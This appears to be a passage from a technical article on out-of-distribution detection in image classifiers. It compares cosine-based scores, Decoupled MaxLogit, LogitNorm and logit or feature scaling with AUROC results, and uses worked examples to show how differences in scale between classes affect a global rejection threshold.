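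| Both | $s\cos\theta_k$ | Angles, and $s$ if it varies by input |

In the earlier example, the first network had weight vectors of length 2 for A and 1 for B, but equal feature projections onto the weight directions. Removing the biases and fixing the weight lengths would give both classes the same logit scale, if the features stayed the same. In the second network, the classes differed in feature length and had typical cosines of 0.8 and 0.7. Fixing all lengths would reduce the ratio between their mean winning logits from 1.71 to 1.14, with the remaining difference due to the cosines. Retraining could change the cosines too.

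*Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) fixes the lengths of the feature and class-weight vectors and trains the network to predict the scale $s$ for each input. At test time, the detector scores an input by its largest cosine, without $s$. *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) uses the largest cosine between an input's features and any class's mean features. Feature length, which can be large for OOD inputs, therefore doesn't affect the score. However, familiar inputs from a class whose features point in many directions will have lower cosines, so a global threshold can reject more of them.

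Zhang and Xiang (2023), in *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, separate length from angle in an already trained network. They leave out the biases and treat all weight vectors as equally long, which makes the maximum logit proportional to the largest cosine times the feature length. Their Decoupled MaxLogit adds the two parts instead:

$$S = \lambda \max_k \cos\theta_k + \|h\|$$

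The method divides each part by its total over ID data before adding the parts, so that their sizes are comparable. The researchers chose the weight $\lambda$ using random noise.

For a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the average AUROC over six OOD datasets was 81.0% for the maximum logit, 81.8% for the cosine alone and 56.9% for feature length alone. Decoupled MaxLogit reached 82.3%, but it missed more OOD images (74.0% compared with 73.1%) at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images. On ImageNet, it raised AUROC from 86.6% to 87.3% and cut the share of OOD images it missed from 61.2% to 54.7%.

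The sum still depends on class differences in length and angle. Suppose typical features have length 15 and cosine 0.8 in class A, and length 10 and cosine 0.7 in class B, with equally many inputs in each. Dividing each part by its average and setting $\lambda = 1$ gives typical scores of 2.27 for A and 1.73 for B. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to the difference in cosine, but no value of $\lambda$ makes the scores equal.

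Training with fixed lengths had a larger effect. Replacing the WideResNet's last layer with a cosine classifier raised Decoupled MaxLogit's AUROC from 82.3% to 85.3%. It also raised the AUROC of feature length alone from 56.9% to 76.4%, although the classifier no longer used that length to choose a label. LogitNorm similarly made logit length more informative by excluding it from the training loss.

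DML+, a version that needs more compute, takes the cosine from one network and the feature length from another. It trains the first network with a loss that gives more weight to difficult images, and the second with a loss that pulls features towards their class means. Its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 91.6%, compared with 85.7% for LogitNorm.

Zhang and Xiang also found that LogitNorm's benefit depended on the network. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-34, LogitNorm had a lower AUROC than MSP with ordinary training (77.8% compared with 81.6%), but it missed fewer OOD images when the threshold accepted 95% of in-distribution images (71.2% compared with 74.7%). On a DenseNet, LogitNorm was better by both measures.

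### Scaling after training

Djurisic, Liu and Nikolić (2025) propose Logit Scaling (LTS) in *Logit scaling for out-of-distribution detection*. LTS multiplies all of an input's logits by a factor computed from that input's feature vector. It leaves the trained network unchanged and requires no statistics from the training data.

LTS builds on work that rescales features. *Scaling for Training Time and Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement* examines methods that set some features to zero and enlarge the rest. It finds that the enlargement accounts for all of their benefit and that removing features hurts detection. Its method, SCALE, therefore enlarges features without removing any. Without biases, multiplying all the features by a number multiplies all the logits by the same number, so scaling features is closely related to scaling logits, as LTS does.

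Multiplying each input's logits by its own factor can correct the order of the earlier pair, in which the OOD input assigned to A had a maximum logit of 9 and the ID input assigned to B had one of 6. With a factor of 1.2 for the OOD input and 2 for the ID input, the scores become 10.8 and 12. The order changes because the ID input gets the larger factor, not because LTS corrects for its class. If all ID inputs get a factor of 2, the class means rise from 12 and 7 to 24 and 14, and the standard deviations from 2 and 1 to 4 and 2. The global threshold also doubles, so the false rejection rates of both classes stay the same. LTS therefore scales each input's logits without removing the differences in mean and spread between classes.

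The ELogitNorm experiments suggest that scaling after training does not improve detection for every network. With ordinary cross-entropy training on ImageNet-200, SCALE had AUROCs of 84.8% on near-OOD data and 94.0% on far-OOD data, both above MSP. On CIFAR-10, its AUROCs were 82.6% and 86.5%, well below MSP's 88.0% and 90.7%. SCALE uses energy instead of MSP as its score, so these differences do not isolate the effect of scaling.

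### Better average detection with unequal classes

The LogitNorm, ELogitNorm and Decoupled MaxLogit experiments pool results over all classes and do not compare the score distributions or false rejection rates of individual predicted classes before and after normalisation. The closest measurement is Zhang and Xiang's ratio of within-class to between-class feature variation, which fell by about 90% on the training images with a cosine classifier. More compact classes may have smaller spreads in their winning logits, but an average over classes does not show whether the spreads became more equal.

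Higher average AUROC does not show that class scales are aligned either. In the example of A and B with normally distributed scores, suppose a new training method lowers every OOD maximum logit by 3 and leaves ID scores unchanged. When OOD inputs are split evenly between the classes, AUROC rises from 80.8% to 95.2%, and the missed detection rate at the global threshold falls from 46% to 18%. The threshold still rejects 0.08% of ID inputs assigned to A and 9.9% of those assigned to B.
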